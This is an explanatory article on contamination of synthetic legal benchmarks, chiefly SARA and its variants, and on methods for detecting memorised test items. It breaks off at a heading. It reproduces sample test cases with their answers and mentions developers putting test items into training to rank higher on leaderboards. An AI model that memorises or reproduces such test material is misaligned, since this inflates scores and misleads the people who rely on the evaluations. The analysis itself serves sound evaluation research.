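# Contamination of synthetic legal benchmarks and the generation of fresh, unseen statutes

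## What is a synthetic legal benchmark, and how does one reach training data?

A synthetic legal benchmark is a set of test questions about legal provisions that no legislature enacted in the form presented. The provisions may be invented, or they may be real statutes that have been shortened or had a rate or condition changed. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, can apply a written rule to a set of facts. Because the provisions differ from the laws in a model's training data, the model should have to rely on the text it is given.

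Researchers normally publish a benchmark with its answers so that others can repeat and compare the results. Companies that train language models gather text from the public web, so they may collect the benchmark too. If a model has learned from the test, a high score may reflect recall rather than skill with new law. The most widely used dataset in tax law is SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment of 2020. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) suspect that such public legal data has entered training collections "directly or indirectly".

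### A case from SARA

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020), which introduced SARA, uses "statutory reasoning" to mean applying legislation to the facts of a case. This involves deciding whether a written rule applies to the facts as stated, and with what result. The term excludes much of a lawyer's work, such as interpreting regulations and earlier court decisions.

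*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) reprints a typical case. Alice and Bob married on April 5th, 2012, and legally separated under a decree of divorce on September 16th, 2017. In what is called an entailment task, the model must answer "entailment" if section 7703(a)(2) applies to Alice for the year 2012 and "contradiction" if it does not. Under that provision, a person who is legally separated from a spouse by a decree of divorce or separate maintenance does not count as married. Answering requires matching the statute's "individual" to Alice and its "spouse" to Bob, looking for a decree, and comparing the dates. The correct answer is "contradiction", because the decree was not issued until 2017.

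In a numeric task, the model must calculate an amount, which in SARA is the tax someone owes. Holzenberger's slides *Statutory Reasoning* (2021) include the rule for married couples filing jointly. They owe 15% of taxable income up to $36,900. If their taxable income is between $36,900 and $89,150, they owe $5,535 plus 28% of the excess over $36,900. A couple with a taxable income of $50,000 would therefore owe 5,535 + 0.28 × 13,100, or $9,203. SARA's cases are harder because the model must first work out the filing status, exemptions and deductions from the other sections.

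SARA contains nine sections taken from the Internal Revenue Code, the US federal tax statute. They cover the tax on individuals (section 1), marriage and related statuses (2 and 7703), deductions and exemptions (63, 68 and 151), dependents (152), and employment (3301 and 3306). Holzenberger and colleagues cut very specific rules, such as those on the employment of sailors, to keep the text to a manageable length. They also made sure that the remaining sections referred only to one another. They kept the Code's numbering, so SARA has sections 63(d) and 63(f) but no 63(e).

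For each subsection, they wrote two short cases by hand, one in which the provision applies and one in which it does not, and a law professor vetted them. This gave 276 entailment tasks. They then made 100 numeric tasks, for a total of 376, by combining pairs of these cases at random and fixing the inconsistencies by hand.

They also translated everything into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. Each subsection became one rule, and each question became a query. The facts of a case became short statements built from 61 basic relations, such as that there is a marriage, that Alice and Bob are the parties to it, and that it began on a certain date. The Prolog version gets every case right, so the statutes and the facts settle each question, given a few everyday assumptions such as that a marriage ends when one spouse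 dies.

Language models in 2020 did no better than guessing on the entailment test cases. BERT, a Google model then in wide use, scored 49% with the statute and about the same without it, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. There was therefore no reason at that point to worry that models had already learned the answers.

### Why testers change the law

The cuts to SARA's statutes were meant to make them shorter and self-contained, not to prevent memorization, a concern that arose with larger models. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on SARA's entailment questions, they left the statute out of the prompt in some experiments. US federal statutes have no copyright and appear on many websites, so GPT-3's training data could well have included them.

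The replies supported this, though they garbled the statute. In one case, Bob is Alice's brother, and the statement is that Alice bears a relationship to him under section 152(d)(2)(A). GPT-3 supplied its own wording of that subparagraph, which included brothers and sisters, and concluded that the statement was correct. The actual subparagraph (A) covers children and their descendants, while siblings come under (B). This error made the recall easy to spot. If GPT-3 had recalled the text accurately, nobody could have distinguished its correct answer from one based on careful reading. When the researchers showed GPT-3 the text of SARA's nine sections, it also gave the exact section number for eight of them.

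Abridging the law does little to prevent this. A model can still answer from memory of the real law wherever the two versions agree, and SARA keeps the original numbering, which makes the matching provisions easier to identify. That memory is misleading where the versions differ, so a low score may come from knowing the real law too well. Holzenberger and colleagues warn that SARA's answers are not those of current law, partly because of their own cuts and partly because Congress has since amended or repealed some provisions and others have been adjusted for inflation.

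A tester can use that conflict by giving the model an altered statute, which is a real or benchmark provision with some of its content changed. If the tester replaces a rate of 28% with 24%, a model that recalls the old rate will give a different amount from a model that reads the new one. Kordjamshidi and colleagues build their variants of SARA, named SARA+, partly in this way.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues went further and invented statutes. They knew of no way to measure how much GPT-3's imperfect knowledge of the Code had affected its SARA results, so they wanted provisions that could not have been in its training data. In one of these statutes, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly, and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or any "frestes". GPT-3 must decide whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle.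 It does not, because section 1001(c) covers portles, and knowledge of tax law does not help in working this out. The invented statutes are less realistic than real ones because they consist entirely of definitions, with no exceptions and no ambiguity.

The term "synthetic statute" covers both invented and adapted provisions, because each was written for a test. Both lose their value in the same way once models have trained on them.

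### Contamination, and what leaks

Developers train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict the next word across a large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of instructions and questions with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. A test item is held out if it was absent from every stage.

Machine-learning datasets have long been split into training and test sets so that models can be tested on cases they have not seen. Holzenberger and colleagues assigned 176 of SARA's entailment cases to training and 100 to testing, and split the numeric cases into 80 for training and 20 for testing. They kept the two cases on the same subsection in the same set, so that a model could not train on one and be tested on the other. The split works when a researcher trains a model on the training set and tests it on the test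 set, but a program that copies web pages in bulk does not separate the two.

Contamination is the presence of a test's provisions, questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, count paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from a test item as contamination, and point out that filters that search for identical runs of words miss such material. Because the definition covers only the training data, showing that the model retained the material, or that its score rose as a result, requires separate evidence.

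It helps to ask what part of a test has leaked, because the parts give a model quite different advantages.

If only the provision has leaked, a model that has learned section 7703 in training can skip reading it, but still has to find the relevant facts about Alice and compare the dates. This leak predates SARA, because the unabridged sections were already on the web. Holzenberger and colleagues noted in 2020 that BERT had trained on Wikipedia, which contains snippets of the Code. An invented provision can leak only through the test or something made from it.

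A question published without its answer does not tell a model what to reply, but it does make the facts familiar. A person or another model can also work out an answer and post it, after which the question and that answer can appear together in training data.

A model that has memorized a question and its answer can reply correctly without using the statute or the facts. How strongly a single correct reply is evidence of memorization depends on the task. An entailment task has two possible answers, so a guess succeeds half the time. SARA's numeric answers range from $0 to $2,242,833, so a model that gives the exact figure without the statute in its prompt is unlikely to have guessed it. A published Prolog program contains the whole derivation, so a model that has learned to reproduce it can give both the figure and a convincing explanation of how to reach it.

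The least obvious thing to leak is the pattern used to construct the items. SARA's entailment cases come in pairs with opposite answers. Their statements mostly follow one form (this section applies to this person for this year), and the people are called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan. A model that has learned the pairing and the answer to one case can infer the answer to the other. In the invented statutes, the person in the question always falls somewhere under the top-level term, and the only issue is through which branch. A model trained on thousands of these could learn to trace a made-up word up a tree of definitions and score well on every new statute built the same way, but still fail on a provision with an exception.

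Holzenberger and colleagues checked whether models could answer SARA's questions from patterns in the cases, without the statute. They trained models on the questions alone, and on the questions and facts, and accuracy on the test cases stayed close to 50%. This is weak evidence that no such patterns exist, because the same models also scored near 50% with the statute included. The experiment mainly showed that they had learned nothing from any of the material, and a stronger model might find patterns that they missed.

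### SARA's public copies

Holzenberger and colleagues first made the statutes, the cases and the Prolog program public in 2020, on a Johns Hopkins University website. The provisions, questions, answers and derivations were therefore available in one place from the start.

A year later, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) introduced a second version in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*. They marked by hand which phrases in each subsection act as placeholders, how the subsections depend on one another, and which values the placeholders take in a given case. They also ran the Prolog solver on every combination of a subsection with a case, which multiplied the available training data by 210. They left the test cases out of this expansion. The accompanying GitHub repository, *SARA v2*, under the account name SgfdDttt, holds the code for the experiments and a script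 that fetches the data from Johns Hopkins, so a crawler that took only the repository would have missed the cases.

SARA reached a much larger audience through *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), an open-source collection of 162 legal tasks from 36 sources. Two of the tasks come from SARA, one on entailment and one on tax amounts. The task page of Hazy Research, a Stanford group, lists 277 entailment samples, one more than the original dataset, under a licence that permits free reuse. Later evaluations often took SARA from LegalBench. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes both tasks, and *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses 96 of the tax-amount cases.

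LegalBench also dropped SARA's original split between training and test cases. Guha and colleagues keep only two to eight items per task as worked examples and use the rest for testing. Going by SARA's original counts, nearly all of its 176 entailment training cases and at least 76 of its 80 numeric ones became test questions. A model trained on SARA's training cases, as intended, would therefore have already seen many of the SARA questions when tested on LegalBench, even if its developer had not crawled the web or acted in bad faith.

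*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes all 100 of SARA's numeric cases and all 276 of its entailment cases among its 6,232 tasks, which cover taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. Dou and colleagues released a reference program in Prolog for every task. In SARA's 2020 release, one hand-written program encoded the statutes for all cases, and each case added only its own facts. For *DeonticBench*, a language model wrote the relevant rules afresh for each question, together with the facts. Dou and colleagues kept a program only if it ran without error and produced the known answer, and allowed one retry. A program could still pass by reaching the right figure through a wrong reading of the statute. Each program nevertheless gives a model in training a complete worked solution, which averages about 945 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one)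 for the numeric cases.

A program for a tax case has to contain the rates and thresholds, so a model that had memorised the program could keep applying those numbers after a tester changed them in the statute's text.

Dou and colleagues released the programs for "analysis and training" and trained on their own collection. They excluded a hard subset, which includes 35 numeric and 30 entailment cases from SARA, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on other material in the benchmark. This protects their own scores but does not restore SARA's 2020 split between training and test cases. At least 70 of SARA's 100 entailment test cases must lie outside the hard subset, where other developers may treat them as training material.

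### Routes around the data files

The most direct way for a benchmark to enter training data is for its files to be copied. Reddy M and Karmakar also list blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions that preserve a problem's structure; instruction-tuning sets that contain benchmark-like questions; and developers who deliberately include test items to rank higher on a leaderboard. SARA provides examples of the indirect routes.

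Test items also appear in papers and talks. The 2023 article on GPT-3 includes the divorce case above, with its answer. Holzenberger's seminar slides contain long passages of the abridged statute, the tax table for heads of households next to the Prolog rule that encodes it, and two complete cases on who counts as a surviving spouse, with the expected results. Removing every SARA data file from a training collection would not remove the article or the slides.

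Derived datasets also spread SARA's content under other names. In *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) built a task of extracting structured facts from SARA's cases, and Dou and colleagues cite this later paper as their source for the dataset. SARA+ is also public, and its makers intend it for future training as well as evaluation. Searching a training collection for the word "SARA" would find only some of this material.

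Finally, developers train models on text that other models have written. Language models wrote DeonticBench's programs and the changed figures and paraphrases in SARA+. A model trained on the programs or on SARA+ would take in SARA's provisions and cases, or close variants of them, even if its developers had never downloaded SARA itself. The developers might not know, because a generated solution may not include the name of the test it came from.

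These copies make it possible that a model trained on SARA, but they do not show that any particular model did. Developers filter what they collect and seldom publish the result, and a crawler may never have visited the Johns Hopkins page. Dates rule out some routes, since a model finished in 2025 cannot have learned from programs released in 2026, though it may have learned from the 2020 files. Blair-Stanek and colleagues considered it possible that GPT-3's training data included SARA, because the dataset had been online since 2020. Even if a copy were confirmed in the training data, it would still be unclear how much of it the model retained. The models that Dou and colleagues tested scored at most 44.4% on the 35 hard numeric cases in DeonticBench, and they would easily have scored higher if they had memorized the amounts. Those 35 cases were chosen for their difficulty, however, so the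 same may not be true of the other 65.

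## What shows that models have already seen published legal tests?

In 2023, when SARA had been on the web for three years, Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could recognize the dataset. They asked it what the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment was. It described a multiple-choice test for law students, lawyers and other legal professionals, which as far as they knew did not exist. They then showed it 20 randomly chosen SARA cases and asked where the text came from. None of the replies identified SARA. The most common answer, given five times, was the website of the IRS, the US tax authority.

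GPT-3 did much better with the law itself, identifying eight of SARA's nine sections from their text. The researchers ran the same test on 530 sections drawn evenly from the 53 titles, or subject divisions, of the US Code. GPT-3 named the exact section only 13% of the time and the right title but wrong section another 50%. Blair-Stanek and colleagues attribute the difference to people being more likely to write about SARA's sections, which are important in calculating individuals' taxes. But GPT-3 could not reproduce the Code's text. When given a section number, it produced statute-like text that was barely closer to the requested section than to the others in the same title.

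A model could therefore know the law without having seen the test. For example, it could learn section 7703 from government websites without ever seeing the test case about Alice and Bob's divorce.

GPT-3's failure to name SARA is only weak evidence that it had not seen the cases, because they could have been copied without the dataset's name. The scores are better evidence, because a model that had memorized the answers would not have needed the statute. With neither examples nor the statute in its prompt, GPT-3 answered 38 of the 100 entailment test cases correctly, or 49 when told to think step by step, which is no better than guessing. With the relevant section in the prompt, it answered 71 correctly, or 65 when told to think step by step.

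### A quiz on SARA's wording

By 2026 the strongest models answered more than 90% of SARA's entailment cases correctly, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to memorization. They gave 12 models a multiple-choice quiz on the exact wording of SARA's cases. The method comes from Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), which assumes that a model trained on a passage can pick out the original wording from close paraphrases.

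Kordjamshidi and colleagues first had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write four rewordings of each case. They told it to swap a few ordinary words for synonyms, such as "resided" for "lived", and to leave names, dates, amounts, section numbers and legal terms unchanged. In a case about Alice's tax exemption, the versions differ only in word choices such as "for" or "during", "other" or "additional", and "equal" or "equivalent".

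Models often favour certain answer positions whatever the options contain, so the quiz has two rounds. In the first, options A to D are the four rewordings and option E is "none of the provided options". The original is absent, so E is always right. The model tends to avoid any position it picks less than 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

In the second round, the researchers replace the rewording in one of the avoided positions with the original. They repeat this for each avoided position and keep the best result. If the model now often picks a letter it had avoided, position bias cannot be the reason.

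Golchin and Surdeanu tested GPT-4 on 100 items from AG News, a collection of news articles. In the first round, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and E 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. It chose B 88 times when the original items were in that position, but never when a fresh set of rewordings was there.

The last step corrects for picks that the model would have made anyway, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

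κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of second-round questions in which the model picked the original, and p_e is the share of first-round questions in which it picked the same position when that position held only a rewording. If p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.10, κ is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89. Kordjamshidi and colleagues use κ to measure contamination.

The table shows each model's quiz result next to its score on SARA with the statutes in the prompt, for the nine models that have both.

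| Model | Quiz, lower figure | Quiz, upper figure | Entailment cases correct | Tax amounts exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 29.0% | 83.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 37.0% | 85.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 44.0% | 89.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 57.0% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.0% | 93.0% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 64.0% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
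| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 73.0% | 89.7% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 82.0% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 81.3% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe the two quiz figures as the lowest and highest κ across positions. The numbers fit Golchin and Surdeanu's convention better, in which the upper figure is the raw share of correct picks and the lower is κ. Every upper figure is a whole percentage, and each lower figure can be calculated from it using a whole-number p_e below 20%. For Gemini 3 Pro, 92% correct and a p_e of 16% give a κ of 90.5%. If so, the gap between the two figures is the correction for chance, not a margin of error. If the quiz used 100 cases, as the whole percentages suggest, sampling error alone would be about ten points either way for a model near the middle of the table.

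These models are no longer their developers' newest, and nobody appears to have published SARA quiz results for later ones.

Models that recognized more of SARA's wording also tended to score higher on its questions. Kordjamshidi and colleagues call this link strong for entailment and weaker for tax amounts, but across the nine models in the table, the correlation with the lower quiz figure is about 0.70 for entailment and 0.76 for amounts. The researchers also had the models translate the facts into Prolog and left the reasoning to a solver with hand-written rules. They describe the link in that setting as weak, and the entailment scores do vary less, from 82.0% to 86.8%, but their correlation with the quiz is still about 0.75.

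With only nine models, the correlations are rough. We would also expect the same pattern if newer and more capable models simply did better at everything, including the quiz. There are exceptions too, such as GPT-5.1, which recognized far less than Gemini 2.5 Pro but beat it on both kinds of question. Kordjamshidi and colleagues accept that the correlation does not establish a cause, so they also built SARA+ and measured how far scores fall when the figures change.

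### What else could raise a quiz score

A high score on this quiz does not show that a model remembers any answers. In Kordjamshidi and colleagues' sample question, all four versions of the case end with the same label, "Answer: Contradiction", so the label cannot help the model pick out the original. A model that had seen only the text could therefore score as well as one that had seen both the text and the labels. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first case input contamination and the second input-and-label contamination.

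The kind of test material leaked affects how much scores rise. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with and without leaked test material. On a reading-comprehension test scored from 0 to 100, the model trained without leaked material got 9.1. Adding the test passages raised this to 9.8, and adding the questions and answers too raised it to 11.5. On a test of classifying film reviews, however, adding the passages alone helped more than adding both. The models were tiny by current standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the models in the table.

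A more damaging possibility is that models can tell the original from the rewordings without having seen it before. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, argue that machine-made rewordings often read less naturally than the original, which lets a model identify it. They ran a four-option version of the quiz on eight benchmarks, and most combinations of model and benchmark scored well above the 25% expected by chance. The sample SARA question may contain such a clue, because three of its four options call an exemption amount "equivalent to $0", where most people would write "equal to".

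Samuel and colleagues also trained the model Llama 2 70B on known portions of six benchmarks and checked whether its quiz scores rose. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 29% to 33% after it was trained on all the test questions. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 37% after it was trained on a quarter of them. Four other detection methods did no better at tracking the contamination, and none of the five agreed closely with any other.

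An experiment by Golchin and Surdeanu comes closest to answering the objection that models simply prefer natural wording. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were newer than the models. The quiz's estimates of contamination ranged from 66% to 87% when the model had seen every item, 44% to 49% when it had seen half, and 0% to 5% when it had seen none. In the last condition, the quiz still set authentic text beside machine rewordings, but the models did not pick out the originals. This is good evidence against a simple preference for natural wording, at least in those models. The quiz was also far more sensitive than asking a model to complete a passage, which detected at most 1% even when the model had trained on every item.

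The two experiments differ in what the models trained on. Golchin and Surdeanu tested for word-for-word leaks. Samuel and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with written-out reasoning, as developers often do when preparing training material. If SARA reached a model mainly through worked solutions, the quiz might not detect it, so the quiz can give false negatives as well as false positives.

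It is also unclear whether Golchin and Surdeanu's reassuring result extends to the models at the bottom of the table. They allowed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a single token of output, so those models had to pick a letter immediately. Many of the newer models reason before they answer, which would let them compare the options. Each rewording changes the original in a few places, usually not the same places as the other rewordings, so the original tends to be the option most similar to the rest. A capable model could therefore identify it without having seen it before. SARA's cases are also formulaic, so a model that had seen some of them could learn the dataset's usual phrases and recognize them in cases it had not seen.

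*DE-COP* (2024) uses a similar quiz for copyrighted books, in which a model must pick a book's actual passage from among paraphrases. Human annotators did poorly at the same task, which suggests that the paraphrases held no clues obvious to people, though a model may notice regularities that people miss. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports faults in the DE-COP data, including error messages, half-finished sentences, and paraphrases between 20% and 250% of the original's length. Kordjamshidi and colleagues guarded against such faults by forbidding insertions, deletions and words that would look out of place in tax law. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied an early form of the quiz to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, notes that this form assumed every model avoided the same answer position. The SARA quiz instead measures which positions each model avoids.

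The paper does not report a run on cases that no model could have seen. Someone could write new cases like SARA's, keep them offline, have the same program reword them, and give the models the quiz. If Gemini 3 Pro picked the unseen originals 5% of the time, its 92% on SARA would be very strong evidence of exposure. If it picked them 60% of the time, most of that evidence would disappear. Without that run, the quiz results make it likely that several of these models had seen SARA's text, but a κ of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the cases were in the training data.

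### Searching the training data

Searching the training data for SARA would be more direct, but outsiders can rarely do this. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Four developers had released their training data. Five more had published figures on overlap with test sets, or an account of how they removed it, in enough detail to be useful. The other 21 had done neither. Developers who report overlap choose which tests to check, and they may leave out a small legal dataset. Even open training data can be so large that most researchers can't afford to search it.

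Zhang and colleagues also describe how test questions can enter training data without leaving a public record. Researchers test a commercial model by sending it the questions, and the company may store these and train later models on them. The contamination quiz sends original SARA cases with their answers, so running it on a commercial model could add to the contamination it measures.

When the training data is available, the usual method is to count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that it shares with the test. As Jiang and colleagues explain, Google counted a test item as contaminated for its PaLM model if at least 70% of the item's eight-word runs appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that fell within a run of more than ten tokens also found in the training data.

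This method is hard to apply to statutes because so much of their language is shared. Section 152 begins "For purposes of this subtitle, the term 'dependent' means", and every copy of the Code contains those nine words. An abridged section in SARA could match the training data almost completely even if the model had never seen SARA. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives a similar example from multiple-choice tests, in which the method treats two different questions as copies because their answer options match.

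Small changes can also hide a real copy. A 15-word sentence contains eight runs of eight words, and all of them include the eighth word. If that word is a dollar amount, changing it removes every match. A SARA case with new income figures could therefore pass the filter with its structure intact, and so could a paraphrase. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* shows that models trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's level on three widely used benchmarks.

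Reddy M and Karmakar checked 513 MMLU questions for contamination in two ways and got very different estimates. A scan for matching wording put contamination at 13.8%, while a test of how well six models could reconstruct the questions flagged 72.5% on average. They stress that their methods agree on which subjects are worst affected. They also reworded questions to refer to things indirectly, and accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average but by 19.8 points in law. The models may have memorized the original wording, or the rewording may have made the legal questions harder to follow. The result for law also rests on a small number of questions, because the test used 100 across six subjects.

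### Detecting reworded copies

Exact matching fails on rewritten test items, so researchers have looked in a model's output for signs that it has seen them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, call these rewritten equivalents "variants". Their method asks the model the same question 50 times, with some randomness in its word choice. For each answer, it adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens and divides the sum by the answer's length. The question's score is the variance of these 50 values.

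The idea is that a model trained on a variant will sometimes follow the memorized solution and sometimes work without it, so its answers will vary more than if it always worked without it. If the model recalls the solution in half of its answers, this mixing increases the variance by a quarter of the squared difference between the average answer with recall and the average answer without it. If it recalls the solution every time, there is no such increase, so the method could miss the items that the model knows best.

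Liang and colleagues tested the method on open models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which they had trained on variants of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a contaminated item scores higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Their method reached between 0.67 and 0.77, while most older methods scored near or below 0.5. Even at 0.75, the method ranks the clean item higher in a quarter of pairs, so it is too unreliable to determine whether a model has seen any single SARA case.

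The method has not been tested on legal questions. It also needs the probability of each token, which developers of closed models often withhold. Liang and colleagues excluded closed models because they could not train those models on variants to create known contamination. SARA's questions about tax amounts might suit the method, since each has one right answer. Questions with several valid lines of reasoning produce varied answers anyway, which makes the signal harder to interpret.

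Copyright disputes raise the same problem. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) studied tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data. The tests became less accurate when the model had trained on paraphrases that kept the meaning, and they conclude that such tests are not enough on their own to prove that a text was used in training.

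A tester can also change the details that might help a model recall a case and see whether its answers change. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested this on CaseHOLD, a benchmark of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. The opinions are public, so a model might have learned which ruling goes with which case name. Arvin had GPT-4o-mini replace all the case names and citations with invented ones and leave the legal discussion unchanged.

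GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. This is fair evidence that it was not relying on case names, but weaker evidence that it was not relying on memory at all, and Arvin does not call it conclusive. The replacements changed about 10% of a typical passage and none of the answer options, so a model that had memorized the passage could still have recognized it. The correct answer also stayed the same, so a memorized answer would still have counted as right, whereas changing a tax rate or a person's income would have made it wrong.

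## How far do scores fall when the statute or the facts are changed?

Kordjamshidi and colleagues built SARA+ by changing the figures in SARA's statutes and cases, so that an answer learned from the published version would usually be wrong. Most of the stronger models lost between 9 and 15 points when asked whether a stated amount was right, but much less when asked to calculate the tax. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the original scores, though other features of SARA+ could also explain the falls.

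### How SARA+ changes the test

Kordjamshidi and colleagues divided SARA's entailment cases into 100 that require numerical reasoning and 172 that do not. GPT-5 scored 98% on the first group and 90% on the second, which is consistent with its overall score of 252 out of 272. Kordjamshidi and colleagues use "numerical" more narrowly than earlier work did. Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted 193 entailment cases that involve numbers and 83 that do not, so at least 89 of the 172 must contain numbers. SARA+ also has 96 numeric tasks.

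To change the rules, the researchers altered numbers and dates in the statute and made the same changes in the Prolog version, without adding or removing any conditions. To change the cases, they changed the figures in the facts by up to 30%. Another version combines both changes. For the 172 other entailment cases, they paraphrased the facts and left the law unchanged. They then ran the Prolog solver to get the new answers. Where a new entailment item needed a false statement, they set its amount 1% to 5% away from the true tax.

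Changing a threshold in a statute can change the tax owed on the same facts. Holzenberger and colleagues quote SARA's section 1(c)(2), under which an unmarried person with a taxable income between $22,100 and $53,500 owes $3,315 plus 28% of the excess over $22,100. With a taxable income of $30,000, Alice owes 3,315 + 0.28 × (30,000 − 22,100), or $5,527.

Suppose a tester raises the threshold to $24,000. Income below it is taxed at 15%, so the fixed sum must also rise, from $3,315 to $3,600. Alice now owes 3,600 + 0.28 × 6,000, or $5,280. The statement "Alice owes $5,527" was true and is now false, so a model that memorized the old label would get it wrong. A new false statement, set 3% too high, would be "Alice owes $5,438."

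The example also shows how the test can go wrong. If the tester changes the threshold in the text but forgets the fixed sum, the tax under the text is $3,315 + $1,680, or $4,995. If the Prolog rule has the corrected sum, the solver still computes $5,280, and a model that reads the text correctly is marked wrong. Some cases also do not test memory, because the change does not affect the answer. A person with a taxable income of $20,000, for example, owes $3,000 under both versions.

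### The scores

The table shows the percentage of the 100 numerical entailment items that each model answered correctly, for six of the 12 models. The models read the statute and the case and answered directly.

| Model | Original | Changed cases | Changed rules | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
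| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues repeated the tests with the Prolog solver, so the models only had to translate the facts, and the solver applied any changed rate or threshold. The approach comes from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, in which Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) also show the model the hand-written rules and the five most similar cases with their Prolog translations.

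With the solver, GPT-5 scored 95% on all four versions of the entailment items. The next table averages the published scores of all 12 models.

| Task and method | Original | Changed cases | Changed rules | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment with numbers, direct | 93.2 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Entailment with numbers, solver | 94.1 | 94.6 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Tax amounts, direct | 58.3 | 52.9 | 56.1 | 49.6 |
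| Tax amounts, solver | 82.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

The contrast between direct answers and the solver is large on the entailment items but much smaller on the tax amounts. GPT-5's direct scores there were 80% on the original cases, 76% with changed cases, 77% with changed rules and 74% with both. With changed rules alone, the average score on tax amounts fell by 2.2 points for direct answers and 3.4 points with the solver, although Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe the direct scores as dropping sharply and the solver scores as comparatively stable. Under the same change, GPT-4o's direct score rose from 10% to 20%, while Claude Opus 4's fell from 49% to 30%.

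Rewording the facts of 172 items lowered the average direct score only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.2%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues take this to mean that the models cope well with changes of wording. It is little evidence for or against memorization, because a memorized answer would still be right after the rewording, as it would in Arvin's test with replaced case names.

### Which falls are larger than chance?

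With so few questions, some of these differences could be luck. For two separate sets of n questions, the standard error of the difference between scores p₁ and p₂ is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

When GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85% on 100 items, the standard error of the difference was 3.8 points. The 13-point fall is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When its score fell from 80% to 74% on 96 tax amounts, the standard error was 6.1 points, about as large as the fall.

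The same model's score can also differ between experiments by as much as the smaller falls. Jurayj and colleagues tested models directly on SARA's 100 tax cases, using the second release of SARA and their own prompt. GPT-5 got 76% exactly right, compared with 80% in the SARA+ experiment, and GPT-4.1 got 48%, compared with 42%. Scores on very small sets are even less certain. On the 35 hard tax cases in DeonticBench, Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% when it wrote its own Prolog, with a 95% interval from 28.5% to 59.9%, even though they sampled four answers for each case.

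So the large falls on entailment need an explanation, and GPT-5's fall on tax amounts may not.

### Is memory the explanation?

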